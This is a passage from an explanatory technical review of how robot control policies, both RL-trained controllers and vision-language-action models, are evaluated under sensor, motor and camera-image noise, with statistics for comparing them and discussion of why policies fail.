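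Episodes of different lengths cause another problem. Glossop averaged the reward over the steps each run lasted, up to 250. In tests with a sudden, lasting disturbance, controllers trained by soft actor-critic scored slightly higher when the disturbance was large because they failed quickly. For example, a pole that falls after 20 steps with an average reward of 0.6 outscores one that stays up for all 250 steps with an average of 0.5. Counting the missing steps as zero corrects this, since the total rewards are 12 and 125. If rewards are negative, however, the missing steps need a penalty, or failing early will still raise the score.

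The *success rate* is the share of episodes that meet a fixed criterion, such as reaching the target without falling. It is easier to interpret than return, but it does not measure how well the robot performed in successful episodes. In the table, A has the higher return at σ = 0.15, but B has the higher success rate.

The *area under the curve* summarizes a sweep in one number. The tester joins the measured success rates with straight lines, calculates the area beneath them and divides it by the highest σ. Over the whole sweep, this gives 76% for A and 75% for B. If the sweep had ended at σ = 0.10, the results would have been 94% and 80%. Because the range affects the comparison, the tester should set it before comparing policies, preferably around the noise expected on the robot.

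*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of score for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. It compared four learning methods on 22 tasks, with observation noise at σ = 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. With this spacing, the success rates at σ = 0 and σ = 0.10 each have 10% of the weight in the area calculation, and the success rate at σ = 0.05 has 30%.

Proximal policy optimization succeeded on only one of the 22 tasks in the normal environment, for an average success rate of 3.4%. Its area under observation noise was also 3.4%, so it appears to have lost nothing. DynSyn-SAC, which simplifies control by grouping muscles, had a success rate of 52.0% and an area of 43.4%. It appears less robust by relative loss but was far more capable at every stage. The comparison is rough because the normal environment already contained some noise.

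The ranking of the two best methods also depended on where the noise was added. DynSyn-SAC beat DepRL, a method with improved exploration, 43.4% to 38.1% under observation noise, but lost to it 46.7% to 53.1% under action noise.

The *half-success level* is the σ at which the success rate falls to half its noise-free value. For A, half is 49%, and the level is σ = 0.168 by interpolation. B's success rate never fell to half, 40%, so the tester can report only that its level is above 0.20. This score is good for locating a sharp drop in success, but it ignores the starting success rate. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time without noise and 6% of the time at σ = 0.20 would also score above 0.20.

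An average return can also hide rare failures. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) compares a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise with one that cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same average return, but most people would prefer the second. To tell such policies apart, Flageat and colleagues subtract a multiple of the *median absolute deviation* from the average return. This is the median distance of the returns from their median, and they chose it because a few unusual episodes hardly affect it.

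That choice can fail on their own example. If a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burnt one 0, the median is 100, and 85% of the returns equal it. The median absolute deviation is then zero, so the adjusted score is still 85, the same as for a robot that scores 85 every day. The *average of the worst episodes* separates the two robots, because the lowest 10% of returns average 0 for the first and 85 for the second. This score needs many episodes, since the worst 10% of 20 episodes is only two. Flageat and colleagues ran each policy 256 times, which would give about 26 episodes to average.

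### Sampling error and shared random draws

Suppose that one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 noisy episodes and another in 15 of 20. The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range for each true success rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes and another in 15 of 20, the 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are about 70% to 97% and 53% to 89%. The intervals overlap widely, so the test has not established which policy is better. Two policies that both had a true success rate of 82.5% would differ by three or more successes in about 30% of such tests.

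Two policies may differ even if their intervals overlap, and a direct test can find a difference when the overlap is slight. Running more episodes narrows the intervals. If one policy succeeds in 180 of 200 episodes and the other in 150 of 200, the intervals are 85% to 93% and 69% to 80%, which do not overlap.

A tester can also compare two policies more precisely by giving both the same starting state and the same sequence of random draws in each episode. Otherwise, one policy may do better only because it got milder errors. Suppose each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 100. With independent draws, the difference between two returns has a standard deviation of 141. If shared draws produce a correlation of 0.6 between the returns, that standard deviation falls to 89, and the tester needs only 40% as many episodes for the same precision.

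For two runs to have the same sensor noise, the noise generator must be separate from any randomness in the policy or simulator. Otherwise, one extra random number drawn elsewhere would change all the later sensor errors. Matching the noise probably helps less with walking robots, because the two robots soon reach different points in their stride, where the same sensor error has different effects.

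Shared draws could not reliably show which policy is better in the 20-episode example either. In the clearest possible result, the higher-scoring policy would succeed in every episode where the other did, and in three more. If the policies were equally good, all three differing episodes would still favour the same policy one time in four.

To compare training methods, a tester also needs several separately trained policies from each, because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of different quality. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 100 between trained policies and 300 between episodes of the same policy. A thousand episodes of one policy would estimate the method's average return with a standard error of about 100. A hundred episodes of each of ten policies would reduce it to about 33 with the same amount of testing. Flageat and colleagues trained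 ten policies per algorithm. But to find out only whether one particular policy is ready for a robot, a tester would run every episode on that policy.

### When success rises again at high noise

A high success rate under heavy noise may mean only that the controller is doing very little. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026) found such a case in a simulated pair of muscle-driven arms, described in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*. They added noise to the motor commands, not the sensors, with a standard deviation of k times the command, and trained controllers at k = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At k = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a command of 0.5, but only 0.004 for a command of 0.02.

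Each controller had to reach for targets with one hand and, in separate trials, hold a hand still against small random pushes. The overall score was the success rate for reaching multiplied by the success rate for holding. For controllers built as a single network, this score was high without noise, fell to between 38% and 53% at the middle noise levels, and rose again at the highest. The overall score could not show which task was responsible, but separate scores showed that reaching stayed good throughout while holding got worse and then recovered.

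At the highest noise level, these controllers had learned to send very small commands while holding. This kept the motor noise low, and the pushes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons, were too weak to move the hand far, so the hand stayed still enough to pass even though the muscles did little to hold it. The rebound remained when Li and colleagues raised the pushes to 1.5 newtons, but at 4 newtons success fell almost to its minimum.

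Sensor noise in training could produce a similar result. A policy might learn to ignore its readings and stand still, and it would get a perfect score on a test that counted every episode without a fall as a success. Recording the distance travelled and the motor effort would reveal the problem, as would repeating the test with a firm push.

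## What noise tests find in controllers that read joint and body sensors

Small errors in joint and body readings can make a simulated robot lose most of its speed. The clearest figures come from Robust Gymnasium, a collection of tasks that Gu and colleagues released in 2025. Its robots range from a two-legged walker with four joints to a humanoid with two hands. Users can switch on a "disruptor" that alters the observations, the actions or the simulated world, and choose whether it acts at every step, once per episode or occasionally. An "in-training" test applies the disturbance during both training and testing, while a "post-training" test applies it only to the finished policy.

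Most noise studies on such robots use the learning algorithms *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), *soft actor-critic* (SAC), or both. PPO runs the current policy for a while, changes it by a limited amount to make the better actions more likely, and then collects fresh data. SAC stores past experience and reuses it many times, and it adds a reward bonus for keeping the actions partly random.

### HalfCheetah under sensor and motor noise

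For their main post-training test, Gu and colleagues used PPO to train HalfCheetah, a standard version of the two-dimensional cheetah. They then added Gaussian noise either to its observations or to its motor commands. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns:

| Noise during the test | Return | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | – |
| Observations, σ = 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations, σ = 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
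| Actions, σ = 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, σ = 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus an effort penalty of at most 0.6. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, even if the cheetah lands on its back, so shorter episodes cannot explain the lower returns. The returns therefore correspond to average speeds of about 6 metres per second without noise and 0.9 to 1.5 metres per second with observation noise at σ = 0.10.

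Raising the observation noise from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers performance by only another five percentage points, because performance is already low at 0.10. The steepest drop must occur below 0.10, and finding it would take tests at several lower noise levels.

Wibowo and colleagues warn that sensor noise and motor noise with equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances, so the table may not show that sensor noise is far worse, as it seems to. HalfCheetah's motor commands run from −1 to 1, so action noise of 0.10 is a tenth of the maximum command. Observation noise reaches the motors only through the policy's gains. If the combined gain for one motor is 3, observation noise of 0.10 disturbs that motor's command by 0.30, three times as much as action noise with the same standard deviation.

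It is also unclear whether the HalfCheetah test added a separate error to each reading, because the example code for Robust Gymnasium adds the same random number to all of them. If the test used that code, independent errors could do more or less harm than the noise it tested.

PPO lost less return when it was trained with the noise. SAC's return on HalfCheetah also fell under noise. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.15 to PPO's observations once every 50 or 100 steps, and the return fell more at the 50-step interval. They also split HalfCheetah's joints between two learned controllers, and the return fell less when they disturbed one controller than when they disturbed both.

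Noise can change a robot's motion in ways that the return does not measure. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) compares the distribution of speeds at which a trained policy settles with and without sensor noise. It uses the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the average amount by which the speeds would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For SAC, this distance rose from 0.04 at the lowest of five noise levels to 0.80 at the highest. Such a shift could make a robot that has to hold a set speed fail even if it never falls.

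### Noise on a reading the policy does not need

Noise can also ruin a policy through a reading that the task does not require. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared SAC, PPO and two other learning methods with a controller that observes nothing at all. It moves each joint along a wave:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

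Here qᵢ is the target angle of joint i, aᵢ is the swing's size and bᵢ is its midpoint. The phase shift φᵢ sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The angle θᵢ advances at one rate during the first half of the wave and at another during the second half, and all the joints share these two rates. An optimizer chose the constants, about a dozen per task, by testing candidate values over whole episodes. Engineers call this *open-loop control* because no sensor reading affects the targets.

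When sensor readings were exact, SAC did much better than the oscillators on four of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, it averaged 10,538, while the oscillators averaged 2,400. On the fifth task, a simulated swimmer, the oscillators led by 356 to 240.

Raffin and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to only the first number in the observation, which in most of these tasks is the height of the body. SAC's score fell rapidly as the noise grew. It also fell when they replaced the reading with a constant 0 or 5. The other learned policies also performed worse, but the oscillators' performance did not drop.

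When they trained SAC again with noise of σ = 0.2 on that one reading, the new policy tolerated the noise much better. They conclude that the original policy depended on the reading but the new one had learned to ignore it, so the reading is not essential.

The height reading is probably redundant, because when a foot is on the ground, the joint angles and the tilt of the body largely determine the height. But ordinary training gives the policy little reason to ignore the reading. Suppose the height varies by about 0.05 metres while the robot runs, and the policy changes a motor command by 4 units per metre of height. In training, this changes the command by only about 0.2, and the policy can learn to compensate through its other inputs. Noise of 0.2 metres changes the command by 0.8, which is almost the whole range from rest to full power.

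The oscillators' immunity has limits. A conventional controller reads the true joint angles and speeds to turn the oscillators' target angles into motor torques. Raffin and colleagues treated that controller as part of the robot and never gave it noisy readings. The oscillators also can't respond to pushes, and their performance fell as well when random forces of 5 newtons struck the robots about 50 times per episode.

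Both approaches were also tried on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. SAC averaged 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where it sent rapid, jerky commands. The oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Sensor noise may have contributed to SAC's failure, but the simulator also did not model the motors' behaviour, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

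### Policies trained to behave simply

If depending less on sensor readings protects a robot, training its policy to behave more simply might help it tolerate noise. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues tested this idea with a file-compression program in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023). At each step, their LZ-SAC method compresses the list of recent actions with and without the new one. The more the new action lengthens the compressed list, the more the method subtracts from the reward. Repetitive movements such as a steady gait compress well, so the policy learns to prefer them.

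They tested the finished policies on seven simulated tasks, with seven noise levels from 0.01 to 0.5 and 50 episodes at each level. Their formula uses these numbers as variances. If that is correct, the standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 0.71. LZ-SAC had the highest average return across the tasks at every noise level.

However, LZ-SAC lost a slightly larger share of its return than SAC. Its score fell to 28% of its noise-free value, while SAC's fell to 30%. At those rates, LZ-SAC stays ahead as long as its noise-free score is at least 7% higher than SAC's. Saanum and colleagues attribute part of LZ-SAC's lead under noise to extra robustness, but its higher noise-free score could account for the lead at that noise level.

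They attribute the robustness to the policy's actions varying less with the state, so that a wrong reading changes them less. This explanation better fits another of their methods, SPAC, which trains a neural network to predict the next action from earlier ones and rewards the policy for being predictable. In a running task, the SPAC policy kept one of its motor commands constant, so no sensor error could affect that command. SPAC lost a smaller share of its return to noise than LZ-SAC did, but on several walking, running and hopping tasks it earned only about three-quarters as much without noise.

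Controllers with high gains can also produce compressible actions. A bang-bang controller switches between two extreme commands, so its actions compress very well, even though its gain is very high near the switching point.

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to observations as well as actions. The *total correlation* of several variables measures how much they reveal about one another:

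C(x₁; …; xₙ) = E[ log ( p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ) ]

It is zero if the variables are independent and grows as they become easier to predict from one another. In this method, the variables are all the actions in an episode and the policy's internal summaries of its readings. Because the exact value is too hard to compute, two networks learn to predict the next summary and the next action from recent steps. The policy earns a bonus when these predictions are good. According to the paper, such a policy reacts only to changes that matter for the task and otherwise behaves much like an open-loop controller.

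The researchers trained 20 policies per method on each of eight tasks and tested them with observation noise from σ = 0.02 to 0.10. The new method had the best average score under noise, ahead of SAC, LZ-SAC and SPAC. The paper shows the noisy scores only in a chart, but it lists the noise-free scores. As a percentage of the best method's score on each task, the new method already averaged almost 100% without noise, compared with 90% for SAC and 80% for LZ-SAC.

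LZ-SAC's score is also surprising, because Saanum and colleagues found that it matched or beat SAC on every task. The difference may come from the SAC baseline, which You and colleagues report was stronger than in earlier work.

A task in which a two-legged walker has to stand gives better evidence of a real gain in robustness. The new method and SAC scored almost the same there without noise (983 and 985), but the new method did better with observation noise. Strengthening its preference for predictable behaviour improved its noise tolerance further. On the cheetah's running task, the new method scored higher than SAC without noise (874 against 811), but about the same with observation noise.

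In another test on the standing task, You and colleagues added readings that varied randomly over time, independently of the robot. A policy can learn to treat such a reading as useful if it happens to rise and fall with a useful one for a while. Their method earned clearly more reward than SAC over ten training runs, which suggests that the preference for predictable behaviour also helps a policy ignore irrelevant readings.

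### A body with 416 muscles

While the cheetah and the walker have only six motors each, the human body that Ou and colleagues tested is driven by 416 muscles, with several pulling on each joint. The team scaled every reading by its usual spread before adding noise, so a σ of 0.10 means an error of roughly 10% of that spread.

Plain SAC succeeded in 12.8% of episodes in the normal environment. Its area under the success curve for observation noise up to 0.10 was 4.3%, two-thirds lower than that. If SAC had kept its full success rate up to σ = 0.02 and failed completely from 0.05 onwards, its area would have been about 4.5%. It succeeded in only four of the 22 tasks, none of which involved locomotion, so this is limited evidence about SAC in general.

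In this benchmark, unlike on HalfCheetah, the methods that were far better at the tasks without sensor noise also kept more of their success when it was added. DynSyn-SAC, which groups muscles together, had an area equal to 83% of its normal success rate, and DepRL, which explores more effectively, had 79%.

Action noise did little harm to SAC, even at twice the σ. SAC's area for action noise up to 0.20 was 15.4%, slightly above its normal success rate, which is possible because the normal environment already contains some noise.

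One likely reason is that the action noise was independent for each muscle. If 20 equally strong muscles pull on a joint, independent errors in their commands add up to only about 4.5 times a single error, because they partly cancel. A false reading of body tilt can shift all 20 commands in the same direction, so that the total is 20 times a single error.

In a separate experiment, Ou and colleagues made the policy control the body's muscles through 128 numbers instead of 416. This raised success at several levels of disturbance, but using 64 or fewer made performance worse. They also let a language model adjust DepRL's reward every 20,000 training steps, but the policy with the unadjusted reward stayed up longer under both observation and action noise.

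### Comparing learning algorithms

The evidence that SAC is more sensitive to sensor noise than PPO comes mainly from Raffin and colleagues. PPO and *augmented random search*, which improves a simple linear policy by trying random changes to its weights, held up best in their tests. The muscle benchmark cannot show whether SAC is more sensitive than PPO, because PPO rarely succeeded there even without added noise.

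The comparison is also unfair because the SAC policies ran several times as fast on HalfCheetah, where SAC averaged a score of 10,538 and PPO 1,770. A faster gait leaves less time to correct a bad step, so any policy that fast might be as fragile. A better test would apply the same noise to PPO policies and to SAC policies from early in training, when they run at PPO's speed.

*Deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which reuses stored experience as SAC does but has no bonus for random actions, also tolerated noise less well than PPO and random search did. This is evidence against the bonus as the cause of SAC's lower tolerance. Random actions in training may still help a policy handle motor noise, since they expose it to movements that differ from its commands. They don't prepare it for false readings, because it still receives accurate readings of each movement's result.

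Random search may benefit from its simple policies. In a linear policy, each gain is the same in every state until a command reaches its limit. A neural network's gains can be low in most states and very high in a few, so noise can make the robot fall even if it enters those few states only occasionally.

Differences between training runs make such rankings uncertain. The ten PPO runs on HalfCheetah had a standard error of 254, which implies a standard deviation of about 800 between runs, or 45% of the average. Chance could therefore explain an odd result from Gu and colleagues, in which PPO policies trained with noisy rewards earned 18% and 10% more than the normal policy in noise-free tests. The 84% loss under observation noise is much harder to explain by chance, because it compares tests of policies from the same noise-free training.

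### Why policies are sensitive to noise

These results suggest three causes of sensitivity to noise, which often occur together: high gains, reliance on readings the task does not need, and training on too narrow a range of readings. All three could contribute to SAC's dependence on the height reading, and training with noise on that reading could have corrected all three, so the improvement does not show which one mattered most.

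High gains do damage even when the noisy readings stay within their usual range. A tester can check for this by adding noise much smaller than each reading's usual spread. In the muscle benchmark, noise of σ = 0.10 increases the standard deviation of a scaled reading only from 1 to about 1.005. If the readings are roughly normal, the share more than three original standard deviations from the average rises only from 0.27% to 0.28%. SAC's success still fell by two-thirds, so high gains are a more likely explanation than unfamiliar values.

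A tester can check whether a policy needs a sensor reading by training another policy without it. If the new policy performs as well on exact readings, the old one was exposed to that sensor's noise for no benefit. Deleting the reading from the finished policy is a poor test, because a policy that has learned to use it may fail without it even if the task does not require it. SAC failed in this way when the height reading was stuck at zero.

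Noise can hurt performance by producing sensor values outside the narrow range the policy was trained on. In the earlier example, the body's height varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. With noise of 0.2 metres, nearly half of the height readings would lie more than three of those standard deviations from the average. Training did not determine how the network should respond to such readings. A tester can check for this cause by limiting each noisy reading to its training range. If performance recovers, the extreme values were responsible.

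That check can miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds normally change together, but independent noise can make a joint appear to move quickly while its angle stays the same. Each reading is within its normal range, but the combination did not appear in the policy's training. Such combinations become more likely as the number of readings grows, so they could also have contributed to SAC's losses on the muscle-driven body.

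## What noise tests find in camera-driven robot policies

A camera gives a policy far more numbers than joint sensors do. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each value, with new errors for every frame. The result looks like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a σ of 0.1 on the rescaled values equals 25.5 on the original scale. Values that the noise pushes outside the range have to be clipped, so strong noise reduces contrast as well as adding grain. At a σ of 70 on the original scale, for example, it brightens black pixels by 28 on average and darkens white pixels by the same amount.

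Other image disturbances affect many pixels together. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours and softens edges, and switching off a lamp darkens whole regions. When someone moves the camera, every pixel may still be accurate, but a cup appears in a different part of the image. A policy that learned to reach from the old viewpoint may reach for the wrong place, as it would with a biased position sensor. Averaging over a patch of pixels cancels much of the independent noise but corrects none of these changes.

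### Policies that learn from demonstrations

Most of the policies in these tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which typically learn from large collections of robot demonstrations, as Lin, Du and colleagues note in *LA4VLA* (2026). They learn to predict the recorded action from the images and the written instruction, usually without rewards or trial and error.

The noise test works on these models too, because it starts after training, however the model learned. The training method can still affect the result. Demonstrations rarely include recoveries from mistakes, so a policy trained on them may never have seen how to return to the usual path after noise pushes it off. A policy trained by reinforcement learning makes many mistakes during training and can learn to correct them.

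### Strong pixel noise and consistency training

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. They applied 17 disturbances one at a time: six to the images, five to the actions, three to the surroundings and three to the wording of the instruction. The table gives some of the success rates for π0, a widely used VLA, before and after extra training for robustness:

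| Disturbance | π0 | With robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian image noise, σ = 70 of 255 | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| A tenth of pixels forced to black or white | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian action noise, σ = 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant action error of 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% |

With image noise at a σ of 70, more than a quarter of the pixel range, π0 still completed half its tasks. OpenVLA, an older model, succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes with the same noise, although Lin and colleagues list a 76.5% success rate for it on undisturbed LIBERO tasks.

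Guo and colleagues conclude that VLAs are more vulnerable to errors in their actions than to errors in their inputs, the reverse of the HalfCheetah result. The contrast is plausible because a network can average over many pixels, while an action error reaches the arm directly. But here too, the ranking depends on the noise levels chosen.

The action noise setting of 0.3 is also doubtful. Actions range from −1 to 1, and in a separate sweep π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at an action noise of 0.05 and to zero at 0.1. A success rate of 31.4% at 0.3 is therefore hard to explain, unless the sweep used a more harmful kind of noise. The 0.3 may be a misprint for 0.03.

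The robustness training builds on the way π0 produces actions, called *flow matching*. The model starts with random numbers and moves them step by step towards a suitable action. To train it, a program blends a demonstrated action A¹ with random numbers A⁰:

A^τ = τA¹ + (1 − τ)A⁰

Here τ is between 0 and 1. From this blend and the observation o, the network v has to predict u, the difference between the random numbers and the demonstrated action. Its ordinary training loss is the squared error of that prediction. The consistency training adds the same loss for a disturbed version of the observation, ω(o):

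loss = ‖v(A^τ, o) − u‖² + ‖v(A^τ, ω(o)) − u‖²

Noise in the image does not move the bowl, so the correct action stays the same. The program trains the network to predict the same demonstrated action from the clean image and the noisy one, without comparing the two predictions with each other. The network therefore learns to respond similarly to both images.

At each step, the program tends to choose the kind of disturbance that currently raises the loss most, but it also favors kinds it has seldom tried. It then changes each pixel by at most 8 on the 255 scale to raise the loss further. The full method also has a third loss term, which trains the model against harmful errors in its actions.

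The method's protection against image noise depends on its input term. Removing that term lowered the success rate under image noise to 55.7%, barely above that of the original π0, while removing the action term left it at 94.5%, as good as with the full method. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances, without the rest of the method, gave 64.1%.

Training apparently included image noise, so the 93.8% measures tolerance of a kind of error the policy was trained on. Training did not include sudden pushes on the arm, and there the gain was much smaller, with success rising from 37.1% to 40.8%.

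### Noise, camera position and starting pose

A policy that tolerates grainy images may still fail when someone moves the camera. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten VLAs or variants of them. Averaged over the ten, success fell by these amounts:

| What changed | Average fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 |
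| Arm's starting pose | 60 |
| "Sensor noise" | 40 |
| Layout of objects | 30 |
| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background | 23 |

This benchmark's "sensor noise" consists of fog and four kinds of blur, with no random pixel errors. The table ranks these degraded images below a moved camera and a changed starting pose, so it doesn't show where Gaussian noise would rank.

The averages also hide large differences between models. π0 lost 15 points to blur and fog, 78 to the moved camera and 88 to the changed starting pose. UniVLA, another VLA, lost 70 points to blur and fog but only 45 to the changed starting pose.

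Many of these policies seem to have learned fixed movements for familiar scenes, which partly explains the large losses. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, the models usually carried out the original task. They also succeeded less often when the target object was in a new place. A policy like this can tolerate image noise partly because it uses little information from the image.

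The policies still need some visual input. Success rates were close to zero when every image was black. When only the outside camera's images were black and the camera on the robot's wrist still worked, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. The wrist camera also helped against blur and fog. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, fell by 20 percentage points with both cameras and by 44 with only the outside camera.

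One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, builds on OpenVLA-OFT and had a final stage of reinforcement learning. It scored 73.8% under blur and fog, against 76.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, so trial-and-error training did not make it more tolerant of degraded images.

Further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised one model's success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under a moved camera, and from 78.6% to 89.3% under blur and fog. Its success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new demonstrations varied the camera and the image quality but not the starting pose, so the model improved most on the kinds of change they contained.

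### Weak noise and a different ranking

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. Each model ran 200 undisturbed episodes and 13,200 disturbed ones. The pixel noise had a σ of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest level, about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255, is less than a fifth of the noise Guo and colleagues used.

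With noise this weak, blur did more harm. π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 70.0% of episodes at the strongest noise level but in only 0.5% at the strongest motion blur. The order was reversed in the earlier tests of π0, where the success rate was 51.4% under noise and 93.7% under motion blur. Those tests used a blur of 5 pixels, which matches the mildest of Chen and colleagues' three settings; the strongest was 15 pixels. Whether noise or blur is worse for a policy therefore depends on how much of each the tester applies.

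Six of the models had these success rates under pixel noise:

| Model | No disturbance | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 64.5% | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 35.0% |

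Success drops most steeply between no noise and a σ of 0.01, which is hardly visible, but the noise itself is unlikely to have caused most of that drop. Almost every disturbance lowered success by around 20 points or more at its mildest setting. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, which barely changes it, lowered π0.5's success rate to 74.5%. Placing one unrelated object in the scene lowered it to 75.5%, yet with five such objects it was 93.0%. The paper does not explain this pattern. Something else may have differed between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

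The change from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.05 is a better measure of the noise's effect. UniVLA lost 22 points over that range, far more than chance would explain with 200 episodes at each level. π0.5 lost four points, too few to distinguish from chance, and TBD-VLA lost none.

The benchmark's overall scores also show that success on clean tasks does not determine success under disturbance. Without disturbances, CogACT, the seventh model, scored 94.0% and AVA-VLA scored 95.0%. With them, CogACT averaged 58.3% and AVA-VLA 49.7%. The first gap is only two episodes in 200 and means little, but the second is much more reliable because it comes from thousands of episodes.

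At σ = 0.03, CogACT scored 65.0% and AVA-VLA 64.5%, so pixel noise did not cause the reversal. About a third of the overall gap came from a single disturbance that added irrelevant requests to the instruction. Under that disturbance, AVA-VLA's success fell to about 1%, while CogACT still completed most of its tasks. The overall score is therefore little help in choosing a model for a robot with a noisy camera.

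Many VLAs also receive readings from the arm itself, and errors in these can do more harm than errors in the pixels. Chen and colleagues added noise to the reported pose of the gripper, with standard deviations rising from 1 centimetre and 5 degrees to 5 centimetres and 15 degrees. Success for π0.5 fell from 68.5% to 31.0%. When they replaced all the arm's readings with zeros, it succeeded in 70.5% of episodes. If the pose noise affected only the readings, as the paper describes, noisy pose readings harmed π0.5 much more than zeroed readings did. Simulated walkers had likewise failed when noise was added to a height reading they didn't need.

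### Image noise on physical robots

Each episode on a physical robot takes time and someone has to reset the scene, so testers run far fewer. Lin and colleagues gave four versions of a VLA 20 trials each on two tasks, pressing the button named in the instruction and placing a drink in a named grid cell. The versions differed only in their early training, or *pretraining*. One had none, and the others learned from short pieces of demonstrations with images, without images, or both. Lin and colleagues expected training without images to strengthen the link between instruction and movement, so that the policy would rely less on visual details.

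They added image noise with a σ of 5 for the button task and 15 for the drink task. These values must be on the 255 scale, since even a σ of 5 would obliterate an image whose values run from 0 to 1. The successes out of 20 were:

| Pretraining | Button, no added noise | Button, σ = 5 | Drink, no added noise | Drink, σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| With images | 10 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
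| Without images | 17 | 11 | 19 | 16 |
| Both | 15 | 13 | 18 | 15 |

The version pretrained with images did better at placing the drink when the images were noisy, 13 successes against 11, probably by chance.

Over both tasks, the version pretrained without images succeeded in 27 of 40 noisy trials and the version without pretraining in 11, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Adding noise reduced the pretrained version's successes from 36 to 27 and the other's from 20 to 11, a loss of nine for each. Pretraining without images clearly made the policy better at the tasks. Lin and colleagues interpret the gap as a gain in robustness. The pretrained version did lose a smaller share of its successes, 25% against 45%, but these samples are too small to establish that it was less sensitive to noise.

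Samples of 20 trials can distinguish a policy that works from one that fails, but they cannot rank several reasonably good policies. The same limit applies to a cup-pushing test in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper built a policy around a simulation of 136 neurons from a small worm. The connections between these neurons stayed fixed, and only the networks that translate images into inputs for the circuit, and its outputs into arm movements, learned from demonstrations. The paper compared this policy with ACT and diffusion policy, two common methods for learning from demonstrations.

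Without disturbances, the worm circuit succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, ACT in 16 and diffusion policy in 14. Qian and colleagues then tested four disturbances separately: image noise with σ = 30, three lamps switched off, a green cloth as background, and moved objects. The worm circuit succeeded in 15 or 16 trials under each, ACT in 8 to 14 and diffusion policy in 0 to 12.

The gaps were widest with the lamps off (15, 8 and 0 successes) and with moved objects (15, 9 and 6). Chance can't plausibly explain 15 against 0, but 15 against 8 is only borderline evidence of a real difference, and the gaps under image noise were smaller. So the test does not establish that the worm circuit handles image noise better than ACT on a real arm.

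In simulation, the difference was much clearer. Qian and colleagues ran four other tasks for 50 episodes each, with a noise σ of 0.10. The worm circuit succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. ACT, which had scored at least 94% on every task without noise, succeeded in at most 26% of episodes on any task.

On the real arm, ACT did not collapse in this way. It still succeeded in at least 8 of 20 trials with a σ of 30, which is about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1 and slightly more than in the simulated tests. The tasks differed, but the training images may also be part of the reason. Real camera images always contain some pixel noise, while simulated images have none unless someone adds it. Because a policy trained on real images has already been exposed to a little noise, a test in simulation may exaggerate how badly the same method would do on a robot.

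### A camera policy that learned from rewards

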